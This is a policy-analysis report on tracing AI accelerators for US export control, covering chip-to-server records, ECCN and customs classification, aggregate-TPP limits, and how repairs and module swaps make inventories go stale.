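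The evidence for this is thin. Tom's Hardware relied on a social media account's description of the bank's research, and called the information unofficial. NVIDIA describes a modular tray whose parts connect through a central circuit board instead of the traditional cables. It planned to contribute the design as an open standard, with support from more than 50 partners. An open standard would let other companies build the trays, but NVIDIA could still supply most of them. The report is unconfirmed but plausible, since NVIDIA already took over the assembly of eight-GPU baseboards some years ago.

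If it is right, NVIDIA or its contractors would make most of the record. For example, if a Vera Rubin rack has the same layout as Gigabyte's GB300 rack, they would take over from the integrator the 36 entries that link superchips to trays, in addition to making the 72 entries for the GPUs. The integrator would make only the 18 entries for the trays and one for the rack. NVIDIA could then tell which tray held any given GPU when it left the factory, without asking anyone else.

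It still wouldn't know which rack the tray went into or who bought the rack, unless the integrator reported it. The record would then break at the tray instead of the board. The modular design could also make trays easier to swap. Chu and colleagues describe the new rack as more modular than its predecessor, to speed up integration, and NVIDIA says the design makes assembly and servicing quicker. The change also wouldn't apply to the eight-GPU Rubin baseboard, which server builders would presumably still install themselves.

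### Missing data or private data

A chip and the server it is built into have separate identities. The data linking the two exist, but the companies that have them keep them private. A court or a regulator can sometimes compel a company to produce such a record, which would be impossible if the record had never been made.

At the chip traceability workshop that NIST held in January 2026, the four large buyers and computer makers in the first session wanted rather different things from traceability. Andersen and colleagues from Google and Microsoft stressed that cloud providers need suppliers' help to authenticate hardware, and pointed out that customers rely on this hardware for confidentiality and integrity. Another Microsoft speaker treated traceability as a tool for managing the supply chain. IBM's speaker described a non-destructive way to detect malicious tampering during chip fabrication,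 which happens well before a chip is built into a server. HP's speaker listed quality, digital security, physical security, regulation and sourcing as areas where traceability helps.

In NIST's summary of these talks, HP's mention of regulation is the closest any of the four companies came to discussing export control. The companies were mainly interested in whether the hardware they received was genuine, and much less in where it went afterwards.

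The workshop's overall findings support the view that much of the data is private. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports that few participants wanted to give up their internal systems for a universal one. Companies were willing to agree on standards and shared terms, but reluctant to expose proprietary data or redesign processes that give them a competitive advantage. Rivals who saw a server builder's full parent-child record for a year's production would learn how many machines it sold, which parts it used and perhaps how often they failed.

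A company can have an excellent internal tracking system that lacks the link an investigator needs. A chipmaker's system, for example, may follow a chip only from the wafer to the shipping dock. The speakers listed for NIST's *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop* included people from carmakers, government departments and chip companies such as AMD, Intel and Micron. None were from NVIDIA, Supermicro or Foxconn, so the workshop is only indirect evidence about what the main builders of AI servers record.

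Large integrators probably do have the data, because they have commercial reasons to record expensive parts and their tests can read the serial numbers. The link is more likely to be lost when small resellers modify servers after they leave the factory, or when a company deletes its build records once the warranty expires. A direct test would be to pick a few hundred servers that have already shipped and ask their builders for the serial numbers of the accelerators inside. The share that the builders could supply, and the time they took, would be better evidence than statements about internal systems.

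Even records that survive may be hard to combine. For example, NVIDIA's "board serial number" identifies a single GPU module, but an integrator could easily record it as the baseboard's. At the workshop, a group of cloud providers and chip companies set a goal of agreeing within about six months on a minimum set of data for automated audits, then testing it in practice and estimating the added cost. In May 2026, Lightman and colleagues wrote that work on NIST's own prototype had still to begin and would do so over the next couple of months, with a workshop on its progress most likely in spring 2027.

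The participants also had no clear consensus on who should pay for traceability, though Lightman and colleagues expect the cost to reach end consumers eventually. For accelerators, the integrator would do much of the extra work of sharing records, while the main beneficiary would be a government trying to enforce its export rules. A separate group of government and industry participants proposed regulations that would require suppliers to identify themselves with standard company identifiers. According to the group's notes, the government must first prove it is willing to enforce adoption or offer incentives for it.

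## What export law counts and what customs filings record

A server builder can keep its parts lists private, but it must classify the goods it exports, get a licence if they need one and, for shipments from the United States, file a description of each one. Officials can see these records without asking anyone's permission. But the shipment records mostly count servers, even though a server's export classification depends on the accelerators inside it.

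### How US rules define a controlled chip

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS runs, give each type of controlled product an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Powerful AI chips have the ECCN 3A090. Whether a chip belongs there depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). For a single chip,

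TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value any of them gives. The rate excludes gains from sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles many datasheet figures.

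For example, NVIDIA rates the module version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, so the TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. Anyone with the datasheet can do this calculation if they know which chip it is.

Paragraph 3A090.a covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the second test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. NVIDIA's L4 card has a TPP of only about 1,940, but the second test covers it because its small die gives it a density of about 6.6. Paragraph 3A090.b covers some weaker or less dense chips, and 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368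 and a low density, so it fell outside these limits, and the government had to impose the April 2025 licence requirement on it separately.

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, "electronic assemblies" and components that contain at least one chip that meets or exceeds the limits in 3A090.a or 3A090.b. A server with one H100 can therefore have the same ECCN as a server with eight. 4A090 doesn't cover a server whose chips all fall just below the limits.

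Some servers have an ECCN other than 3A090 or 4A090, often because they contain encryption. If they also contain a chip that meets the limits, BIS marks them with a ".z" paragraph under that other code. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 5A002.z and 5A992.z as examples. An official who searches export filings only for 3A090 and 4A090 could miss many AI servers.

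### A server with its modules removed

The invented server S-100, which contains baseboard B-20 and its eight modules, comes under 4A090 or a .z paragraph as shipped. If a technician removes B-20, the server no longer contains a 3A090 chip and is classified as an ordinary computer. It may still need a licence, for example if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that need a licence for goods others can buy freely.

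B-20 is an electronic assembly containing 3A090 chips, so 4A090 still applies to it outside the server. The same is true of a single module such as M-5. Taking the server apart doesn't remove the licence requirement from any part that contains the accelerators.

Most countries assign customs codes using the Harmonized System, an international list of codes whose first six digits are the same everywhere. It classifies goods largely by their form and function. S-100 has two ordinary processors and can work as a computer without its GPUs, so its customs code is probably 8471.50 with or without the B-20 baseboard, even though removing the baseboard changes its export classification.

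The entries below are typical. Exporters classify their own products first, and customs authorities sometimes disagree with them or with each other.

| Item | Accelerators inside | Likely ECCN | Likely customs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged accelerator | 1 | 3A090 | 8542.31, processors and controllers |
| Single module | 1 | 4A090 or .z | 8473.30, computer parts |
| Plug-in card | 1 | 4A090 or .z | 8473.30, or 8471.80 for other computer units |
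| Baseboard with eight modules | 8 | 4A090 or .z | 8473.30 |
| Server without its baseboard | 0 | An ordinary computer or encryption entry | 8471.50, processing units |
| Complete eight-GPU server | 8 | 4A090 or .z | 8471.50 |
| Rack-scale system | 72 | 4A090 or .z | 8471.50, or 8471.49 for computer systems |

An exporter could enter a quantity of one for every row of this table. Code 8471.50 also covers servers that run websites and payrolls, and 8473.30 also covers computer parts unrelated to AI. Countries can subdivide these codes by adding digits, but the codes have no digit for TPP.

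When a chip is built into a foreign-made server, whether US export controls apply can depend more on the server as a whole. Under the usual *de minimis* rules, a foreign-made product can fall outside US control if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, generally up to 25% or 10% depending on the destination. An accelerator usually accounts for too much of an AI server's price for the server to qualify. In November 2026, BIS also made this exclusion unavailable for certain data-centre uses. Morrison Foerster calls the change a "see-through" provision because the control reaches the American chips inside the foreign product.

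### Four documents and their fields

The Census Bureau's Foreign Trade Regulations set out the fields of electronic export information. The exporter or its agent identifies the parties, the country of ultimate destination, the port, the carrier, the date and the means of transport. For each type of goods, the filing gives a customs code, a description, a quantity with its unit, a value and a shipping weight. The filer also enters a code for the type of licence or exemption, and adds the ECCN and licence number if the goods need them. For example, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, a notice to export filers, announced codes C76 and C77 so that filers could show which of two kinds of approved data-centre operator authorisation a shipment relied on.

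Invoices and packing lists are commercial documents, and their contents vary more. The invoice covers the sale, including the price, while the packing list shows what is in each carton or pallet. An importer uses both to prepare the destination country's import declaration.

| Information | Electronic export information | Invoice | Packing list | Import declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and recipient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
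| Description and quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Weight | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Usually |
| Customs code | Yes | Often | Rarely | Yes |
| ECCN | If the goods need it | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually not |
| Number of accelerators | No field | If the seller adds it | If the seller adds it | Usually no field |
| Server serial number | No field | If the seller adds it | If the seller adds it | Usually no field |
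| Accelerator serial number | No field | If the seller adds it | If the seller adds it | Usually no field |

The Foreign Trade Regulations don't require a serial number for a server or an accelerator, but they do require anyone exporting a used car to report its vehicle identification number, or a product number if it has none. The US export system can evidently handle a unique number for each item, but the government has not required one for AI hardware, which may cost far more than a car.

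BIS gets a little more detail when it issues a licence. The application form has fields for the manufacturer and model number as well as the ECCN, quantity and price, so an official who can see both the licence and the export filing may be able to work out which model of server left the country. The form has no field for serial numbers, and the factory may not have built the machines yet when the exporter applies.

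Electronic export information also exists only for goods that leave the United States. An integrator in Taiwan that sends a server to Malaysia normally makes no US filing. US law can still require a licence for that shipment, because BIS controls certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of this control for advanced chips. Since much of the industry assembles its servers outside the United States, many shipments that US law controls will appear only in other countries' customs records.

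The general record-keeping rules require exporters to keep contracts, correspondence, accounts and other records of a controlled transaction for five years, but they don't require a seller to create a manifest listing the accelerators in an exported server. If the seller has one, it probably has to keep it for the same five years, even if the warranty expires sooner.

### From a customs line to 12 million TPP

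Until recently, officials mostly needed TPP to decide whether a single chip was powerful enough to need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, also requires them to add up TPP across multiple chips. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they can't buy the hardware. BIS had held since 2009 that the export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

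An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the accelerators are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted customers access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Restricted customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of the chips or other products in the relevant group (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026).

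The limit is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which took the figure from TechCrunch. (The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak computing speed.) Dividing 750 by eight gives about 94 servers. Using the TPP of 15,824 from the datasheet gives a slightly higher number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

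So 94 full servers, with 752 accelerators, stay just under the limit, and a 95th exceeds it by bringing the total to about 12.03 million. The next table shows the same calculation for other hardware, using NVIDIA's published peak speeds without sparsity.

| Hardware | TPP per accelerator | Accelerators needed to exceed the limit | Full machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 modules, eight per server | 15,824 | 759 | 95 servers |
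| H100 plug-in cards, eight per server | 12,104 | 992 | 124 servers |
| B200 modules, eight per server | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers |
| GB300 rack, 72 per rack | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |

Even the name "H100" isn't enough to do the conversion, because the H100 card is slower than the H100 module. Three GB300 racks are enough to exceed the limit, but a customs form might list them as a quantity of three.

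Suppose an official in the destination country has one line from an import declaration, for 100 units under code 8471.50, described as "servers". That line could describe any of four shipments with different totals. If the servers have no accelerators, the total is zero. If each has four H100 modules, it is about 6.3 million, well under the limit. With eight H100 modules each, it is about 12.7 million, and with eight B200s each, it is 28.8 million.

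The declared value would help indicate what is inside. Servers worth a few thousand dollars each are unlikely to contain eight H100s, and servers worth several hundred thousand dollars probably contain accelerators of some kind. But prices also vary with memory, storage and market conditions, so the value is a poor way to count chips. A model number would be better, though the same model can come in several configurations.

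In general, the official needs to calculate

A = N × g × t × r

where N is the number of servers, g is the number of accelerators in each, t is the TPP of one accelerator and r is the share of the computing power that restricted customers can use. The customs line gives only N. The parts list and the datasheet would give g and t, but r is in the data centre's contracts with its customers. If those contracts give restricted customers 90% of the 100 eight-H100 servers, A falls to about 11.4 million and the operator is under the limit again.

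The official also has to avoid counting the same GPUs twice. A barebones server may appear on one line and its baseboard on another, perhaps months apart. If she assumes every server on the first line contains eight GPUs and then adds the GPUs on the second, she will count each one twice. If she ignores the second line because it has the code for computer parts, she may miss the GPUs.

She then needs to know which buildings to count together. The limit applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by putting 50 servers in each of two connected buildings. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must combine the access it sells to separate restricted customers. Two officials with the same inventory could therefore reach different totals.

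A data centre that lawfully imported its servers may need a licence if it later rents more than 12 million TPP to restricted customers, even if the servers never move. No new customs filing would record the change.

### Who reports what under the new rule

The November rule creates a new source of information for some shipments. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to be routes for diversion. The requirement excludes recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter meets the reporting requirements, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes as monthly.

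How useful those reports are for tracing will depend on what they count. The rule's summary mentions "certain reporting requirements" but doesn't specify a unit. A monthly count of servers would have the same weakness as a customs line. A total in TPP would let BIS compare shipments with the 12-million limit but wouldn't identify any particular machine, since 36,000 TPP could be one B200 or three slower H100 cards.

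The Bureau of Industry and Security has abolished the scheme that came closest to keeping a running inventory. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let approved operators, called Data Center Validated End Users, receive accelerators and other data-centre equipment without a separate licence for each export. These operators had to keep inventory logs. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the scheme into universal and national versions and gave operators limits in TPP for different parts of the world. In May 2025, the government announced that it wouldn't enforce that rule.

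According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule removed the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, along with two licence exceptions from the same period. The duty to keep inventory logs came with the authorisation, so it has presumably gone too. BIS now has licence requirements for particular countries and a control on renting out computing power in place of the worldwide licensing system. *Controls In The Cloud* also describes an exception for the United Arab Emirates that covers transactions involving only preapproved entities, the new rule's closest equivalent to the old list of trusted operators.

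The new exclusion moves the reporting from the holder to the seller. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or company that transfers the goods within a country files the reports. That company knows what it delivered but may never learn about later repairs.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before the sale goes ahead. These records are relevant to r, the share that restricted customers can use, but not to g, the number of accelerators in each server.

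BIS counted differently in its January 2026 rule on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026). The rule lets officials consider licence applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 but not the B200. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the Chinese recipient must have procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

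The 50% limit is meaningful only if shipments to both countries are counted in the same unit. Suppose NVIDIA's customers in the United States receive 100 eight-GPU servers and its Chinese customers receive 400 single modules. Counted in accelerators, Chinese shipments are 400 against 800 for the United States, exactly 50%. By the line quantities on shipping documents, they are 400 against 100, eight times the limit. NVIDIA should have little trouble counting its own chips, but a customs official checking compliance from trade data could easily get the wrong answer.

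The requirement for independent testing in the United States before export could produce better evidence. If the laboratory tests every chip, not just a sample, and records serial numbers as well as performance, there will be a record of each chip about to leave the country.

### Three limits of trade data

Trade data can be misleading even when everyone fills in the forms honestly, because a sale and a delivery may be in different countries. Singapore accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never cross its borders. Subtracting the chips in Singapore's data centres from the chips sold to Singapore would leave a large shortfall, most of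 which would have an ordinary commercial explanation.

Company names also make tracing difficult, as the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, shows. In November 2026, BIS added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List because of what it called a significant risk that they were or would become involved in diversion. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* lists them as Megaspeed International, PT Megaspeed International, Megaspeed (Thailand), MSFusion, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. A search of import records for "Megaspeed" would find three of the seven. The listing is an administrative decision about risk and doesn't prove that any company diverted accelerators. The published document didn't specify the products involved or their intended recipients.

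Even a complete list of Megaspeed's imports would only count servers as they arrived, without showing how many accelerators they contained or where they are now. Singapore's authorities have investigated potential false declarations about server purchases in this case, and if any declarations were false, the import records would be unreliable too.

Malaysia starts with less information. On 1 December 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked the United States for a list of the companies that import NVIDIA's AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Import declarations include the importer's name, so a likely explanation is that customs can list the importers of computers but can't tell which of those computers contain controlled accelerators.

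A list of buyers would help Malaysian customs decide which declarations to examine, and the government wants to use it to monitor whether the equipment later goes elsewhere. But NVIDIA's sales records often end with the server builder, so the list would have to come partly from server builders and resellers.

Johari has also said that data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The two figures would be more useful together. NVIDIA's eight-H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 of them, just enough to exceed the 12-million limit, would need a little under one megawatt before cooling. If a data centre disclosed 1,000 such servers but never drew more than two megawatts, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. The servers might be idle, still in their boxes or somewhere else. Officials can't tell from power use which accelerators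 are present, and newer ones provide more TPP for each kilowatt, but they can use it as a check that doesn't depend on the importer's description of the goods.

False descriptions are a harder problem. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 GPUs, with shipping papers that misdescribed the goods. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that another defendant had taken part in a scheme to relabel GPUs before export.

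A search of export filings for AI hardware would miss a shipment like this, because the search relies on the exporter's description. If filings had a field for serial numbers, a smuggler could still enter a false one, and goods described as ordinary computer parts might not need one at all. The field would be more useful when an exporter declared an AI server, since customs could then ask the manufacturer whether the number was real and which accelerators the server contained when it left the factory.

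## What happens when boards and modules change places

A server normally keeps its serial number for as long as it is in service, even when technicians replace the parts inside it. If customs asks the manufacturer which accelerators were in the server when it left the factory, the answer may therefore be several years out of date. How far it differs from the server's current contents depends on which parts technicians have replaced and how often.

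### Which part a technician replaces

Technicians can replace a single GPU in an eight-GPU H100 server, as they can in the B200 server. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* tells them to inspect the connectors on the GPU and the baseboard, and to replace whichever part is damaged. So they may not know which part they will replace until they open the server.

A new baseboard may come with or without GPUs. In Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU baseboard*, a technician takes all the GPUs off the old board before fitting the new one, so the same eight modules presumably go back into the server. The board can also be removed with its GPUs attached. In Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex*, two people lift the loaded board out by a pair of handles, which they leave on if they are shipping it back. Dell tells technicians not to remove any GPUs when they replace an A100 baseboard,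 which suggests that its replacement boards arrive with GPUs fitted.

These repairs change a parent-child record in ways that are easy to misread. The table shows a hypothetical server, S-100, with baseboard B-20 and modules M-1 to M-8, in a case where the maker has already recorded which chips are on each new module or loaded board.

| What the technician replaces | Accelerators in S-100 that change | Links that end | Links that begin |
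|---|---|---|---|
| Module M-5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseboard B-20, keeping its modules | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Baseboard B-20 with its modules | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Replacing a board with one that already carries eight new accelerators adds only one link to the record, from the new board to the server. If the replacement board is bare, technicians move the eight existing modules onto it, and each module must then be linked to the new board even though no accelerator is new. The number of changes in the record is therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators have left the building.

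For one rack-scale system, Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* covers replacing a whole compute tray, but not any smaller part that contains GPUs. If each tray holds four GPUs, as in Gigabyte's GB300 rack, replacing a tray because one GPU failed can also remove three working GPUs from the rack.

NVIDIA's list of customer-replaceable parts for the DGX H100 server includes the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can serve as the server's root of trust, but not the GPUs. If a signed parts list is tied to that chip, replacing the chip means the signed list no longer matches the server, even though all eight GPUs are still there.

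A new module has its own serial number, but the maker has to link that number to the server. Lenovo's procedure for removing an H100 has no step for writing down the module's number, though the maker's support desk will probably record it anyway for warranty claims. NVIDIA requires a return number for anything a customer sends back for repair and lets customers install only the replacement it supplies, so its support desk should at least have the data to make the link. The maker may have no record of the swap if an owner repairs a server after the warranty expires or takes a module from one server to fix another.

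### Four ways to rearrange the same chips

Suppose a data centre has S-100 and several similar servers in one room. One of them, S-200, holds modules M-9 to M-16, which carry chips C-9 to C-16. On the day of delivery, three records are correct:

- The chip record gives each accelerator's owner, site and server.
- The server record gives each server's owner, site and number of accelerators.
- The owner's inventory gives each server's serial number, asset tag and rack position, and the serial numbers of its modules.

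Technicians then make one of the changes below, and nobody updates anything.

| Change | Chip record | Server record | Owner's inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-5 and M-13 change places between S-100 and S-200 | Wrong server for two chips | Correct | Wrong module lists for two servers |
| B-20, with its modules, moves from S-100 to S-300, an empty chassis | Wrong server for eight chips | Wrong counts: S-100 has none and S-300 has eight | Wrong module lists for two servers |
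| A new chassis, numbered S-101, replaces S-100's chassis around B-20 | Eight chips listed in a server that no longer exists | Lists S-100, which is gone, and omits S-101 | Wrong server serial number, but correct modules and position |
| S-100's modules replace failed ones in four other servers, two in each | Wrong server for eight chips; eight failed chips still listed as installed | Wrong count for S-100, which has none | Wrong module lists for five servers |

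A technician might swap two modules to find out whether a fault follows the module or stays with the slot, moving chip C-5 from S-100 to S-200 and C-13 the other way. This does no harm at first, since the room's total TPP stays the same. But if the owner later sells S-200, C-5 leaves with it, while the chip record shows C-5 still in S-100 and C-13 as sold. An investigator who then finds C-5 abroad would suspect the first owner, when she should be talking to the buyer of S-200.

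When the baseboard moves, the server record's total stays correct because the errors in the two servers' counts cancel out. But if the owner scraps the empty S-100 and deletes its entry, the total falls by eight while all eight accelerators are running in S-300. Correcting the accelerators' location takes one change in a parent-child record, to the entry for B-20, but eight changes in a chip record that lists the server separately for every chip.

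Replacing the chassis is physically almost the same as moving the baseboard, since B-20 ends up in a different metal box either way. The errors in the table arise only because the new box has a new number. If it takes over the number S-100, all three records stay correct. Chassis replacement is an ordinary job, included in Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* for a GPU server. Lenovo also expects a server to keep its serial number when parts are replaced. According to its *Update the machine type and serial number*, technicians who replace a system board must then update the machine type and serial number on the new one. One of Lenovo's server manuals makes the serial number compulsory at this step but the asset tag optional. After such a repair, a search by electronic asset tag might miss the server, though a search by serial number would still find it.

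The last case is the most awkward for a checker. The server record lists 40 accelerators in five servers, but only 32 are now installed. The other eight are the failed modules, which may be on a shelf, at a repair centre or in a scrapyard. The server record would look the same if somebody had removed eight working modules.

In all four cases the chip record still lists the right owner and site for every working chip, because no chip left the room. A regulator who only wants to know which site has each accelerator could leave servers out of the record and ignore these exchanges. But once the owner sold or moved a single server, the regulator would need to know which chips went with it.

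### Six replacements among 1,056 GPUs

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) gives a rare public count of how often operators replace recent GPUs. It uses error logs from Delta, a university computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. Over 895 days of data on the A100s and 146 days on the H100s, the operators replaced four A100s that failed to boot and two H100s with memory errors that the chips' own repair mechanism couldn't fix.

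The data show six replacements over 11.7 million GPU-hours (about 1,340 GPU-years), a rate of about 0.45% a year. Avellar and Grunewald use this figure and express it as roughly nine replacements a year for every 2,000 chips.

Six replacements are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If failures are random and the underlying rate is steady, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16% to 0.97% a year. The rate was about 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s, but with only two H100 replacements, the difference could easily be due to chance.

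Cui and colleagues were studying errors, not tracing parts, and they identified each GPU by its server and its address on the data bus. Their method therefore wouldn't reveal whether two modules had changed places. Their count of replacements also excluded those made during an initial testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced an unstated amount of hardware. A factory's parts list could therefore be out of date before a new cluster opens to its users.

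Delta also differs from a commercial AI data centre. Its H100s are part of GH200 superchips, which join each GPU closely to a CPU, and Cui and colleagues warn that standalone H100s may fail differently. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. A company training a large model would probably work its GPUs harder, and might replace more of them.

Older GPUs failed far more often. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. Those GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and the model uses a rate of 0.3 failures per GPU per year, more than 60 times Delta's replacement rate of 0.45%. Cui and colleagues did not compare Delta with Titan directly because Titan's GPUs lacked several newer ways of recovering from errors. The gap is still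 a good reason not to assume that Delta's rate holds for other GPUs.

### How quickly a factory list goes out of date

Suppose each GPU has the same chance r of being replaced in any year, independently of the others. The chance that a machine with n GPUs contains at least one that wasn't there at delivery, after t years, is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵗ

At Delta's rate, an eight-GPU server has about a 13% chance (1 − 0.9955³²) of containing at least one new GPU after four years. For a 72-GPU rack, the chance is about 73% (1 − 0.9955²⁸⁸). The next table adds the results for both ends of the confidence interval.

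| Replacements a year | Eight-GPU servers with a new GPU after four years | 72-GPU racks with a new GPU after four years | GPUs that are new after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 5% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 0.45% | 13% | 73% | 1.8% |
| 0.97% | 27% | 94% | 3.8% |

After four years at the middle rate, a rack has received about 1.3 new GPUs on average. One new GPU is enough to make a rack's factory list wrong, so most racks no longer match their lists, even though more than 98% of the entries for individual GPUs are still correct.

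Real failures may not be independent. A cooling fault or a bad production batch could damage several GPUs in the same machine, and then the same number of replacements would affect fewer machines. The four-year figures also assume a steady rate. Cui and colleagues found no clear trend over time in the error rate once Delta was in normal operation, but even their A100 data cover less than two and a half years. The figures would be too low if GPUs start to wear out after that.

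Replacing a whole board or tray whenever one GPU fails makes more of the list wrong. It doesn't change the share of lists that are out of date (13% for eight-GPU servers and 73% for racks), because a single new GPU already makes a list out of date. If technicians replace the loaded baseboard each time, about 13% of all GPUs in eight-GPU servers are new after four years, up from 1.8%. With four-GPU trays, the share of new GPUs in racks is 1 − 0.9955¹⁶, or about 7%. All of these are minimum figures, because replacing a tray for a faulty CPU or a baseboard for a damaged socket can also bring in new GPUs.

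If the maker repairs a returned board and supplies it to another customer, the seven healthy GPUs on it arrive at a site that has no record of their history.

### A reason to update the record

Parent-child records are still workable at these rates, but somebody has to update them. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year at Delta's rate, a little more than one a day. For a single module, the update needs only the old and new serial numbers, the baseboard's serial number and the date. Avellar and Grunewald point out that data centres already have processes for swapping failed chips. The update could therefore be one more line on an existing work order.

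Reporting is useful even if owners miss some replacements. If they reported nine out of ten, the share of machines with an unreported new GPU after four years would fall from 13% to about 1.4% for eight-GPU servers, and from 73% to about 12% for racks.

Even a careful technician can enter the wrong position, because the same socket can have several numbers. On Lenovo's H100 server, the socket labelled SXM 5 is slot 17 in the server's management controller and module 5 in NVIDIA's software, while SXM 6 is slot 20 and module 6. Someone who reads "slot 17" in a repair log can easily misread it if they don't know which numbering the technician used. The serial numbers of the module and baseboard are safer, since they are enough to find the server.

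Maintenance is a bigger problem for signed parts lists that cover a whole rack. At Delta's rate, 73% of racks would no longer match their original list within four years, usually because of a legitimate repair. Unless someone issued a delta certificate after each repair, checkers would soon learn to ignore mismatches.

### Telling a repair from a removal

In a completed repair, one module leaves and another arrives. If a module leaves and nothing replaces it, the site should be able to say where it went. For a whole data centre, a checker can calculate

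missing = delivered + replacements received − installed − spares − returned − sold or scrapped

Suppose a data centre received 2,000 GPUs in 250 servers, then 36 replacements over the next four years. The checker finds 1,996 GPUs in the servers and four on a shelf, and the maker confirms that 36 failed modules came back. The owner has not sold or scrapped any, so the number missing is 2,000 + 36 − 1,996 − 4 − 36 = 0. If the maker had received only 30, six modules would be missing. They might be in transit or at another repair shop, but the checker would know how many to ask about, and the site's records should give their serial numbers.

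An inspector should match serial numbers as well as totals, because two errors can cancel out in the totals. The maker's confirmation of a warranty return is especially useful because it doesn't come from the owner. Modules that the owner says it scrapped are therefore harder to check than modules returned under warranty, unless the recycler also recorded their serial numbers.

The number of claimed failures can also help the checker. At Delta's rate, a site with 2,000 GPUs would replace 36 in four years, or about 78 at the top of the confidence interval. If an owner reported 200, the checker would have good reason to ask for the repair records. She couldn't infer diversion from the number alone, since a hot data centre or a bad batch of GPUs could also cause that many failures.

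A logged error is weak evidence that a particular GPU had to leave the server, because most faults end with a reset or a reboot. Delta's A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, but only four of the GPUs needed replacing.

A GPU that doesn't respond to a remote check will usually be back soon. Delta's A100 servers were available about 99.4% of the time, so at a site with 1,000 similar servers, about six would be down at any moment. After one memory error, an H100 server was out of use for 19 hours. A checker who gets no reply should try again over the following days before asking for a repair record. She also has to allow for the wait between removing a failed module and receiving its replacement, when an honest operator's server may run with seven GPUs or be switched off.

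Attestation probably wouldn't have worked on four of the six GPUs that Delta's operators replaced, because those four couldn't boot. For a module that can't boot, the best evidence of a repair is likely to be the maker's receipt, with a serial number that matches the original sale.

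## What a server serial number proves at an inspection

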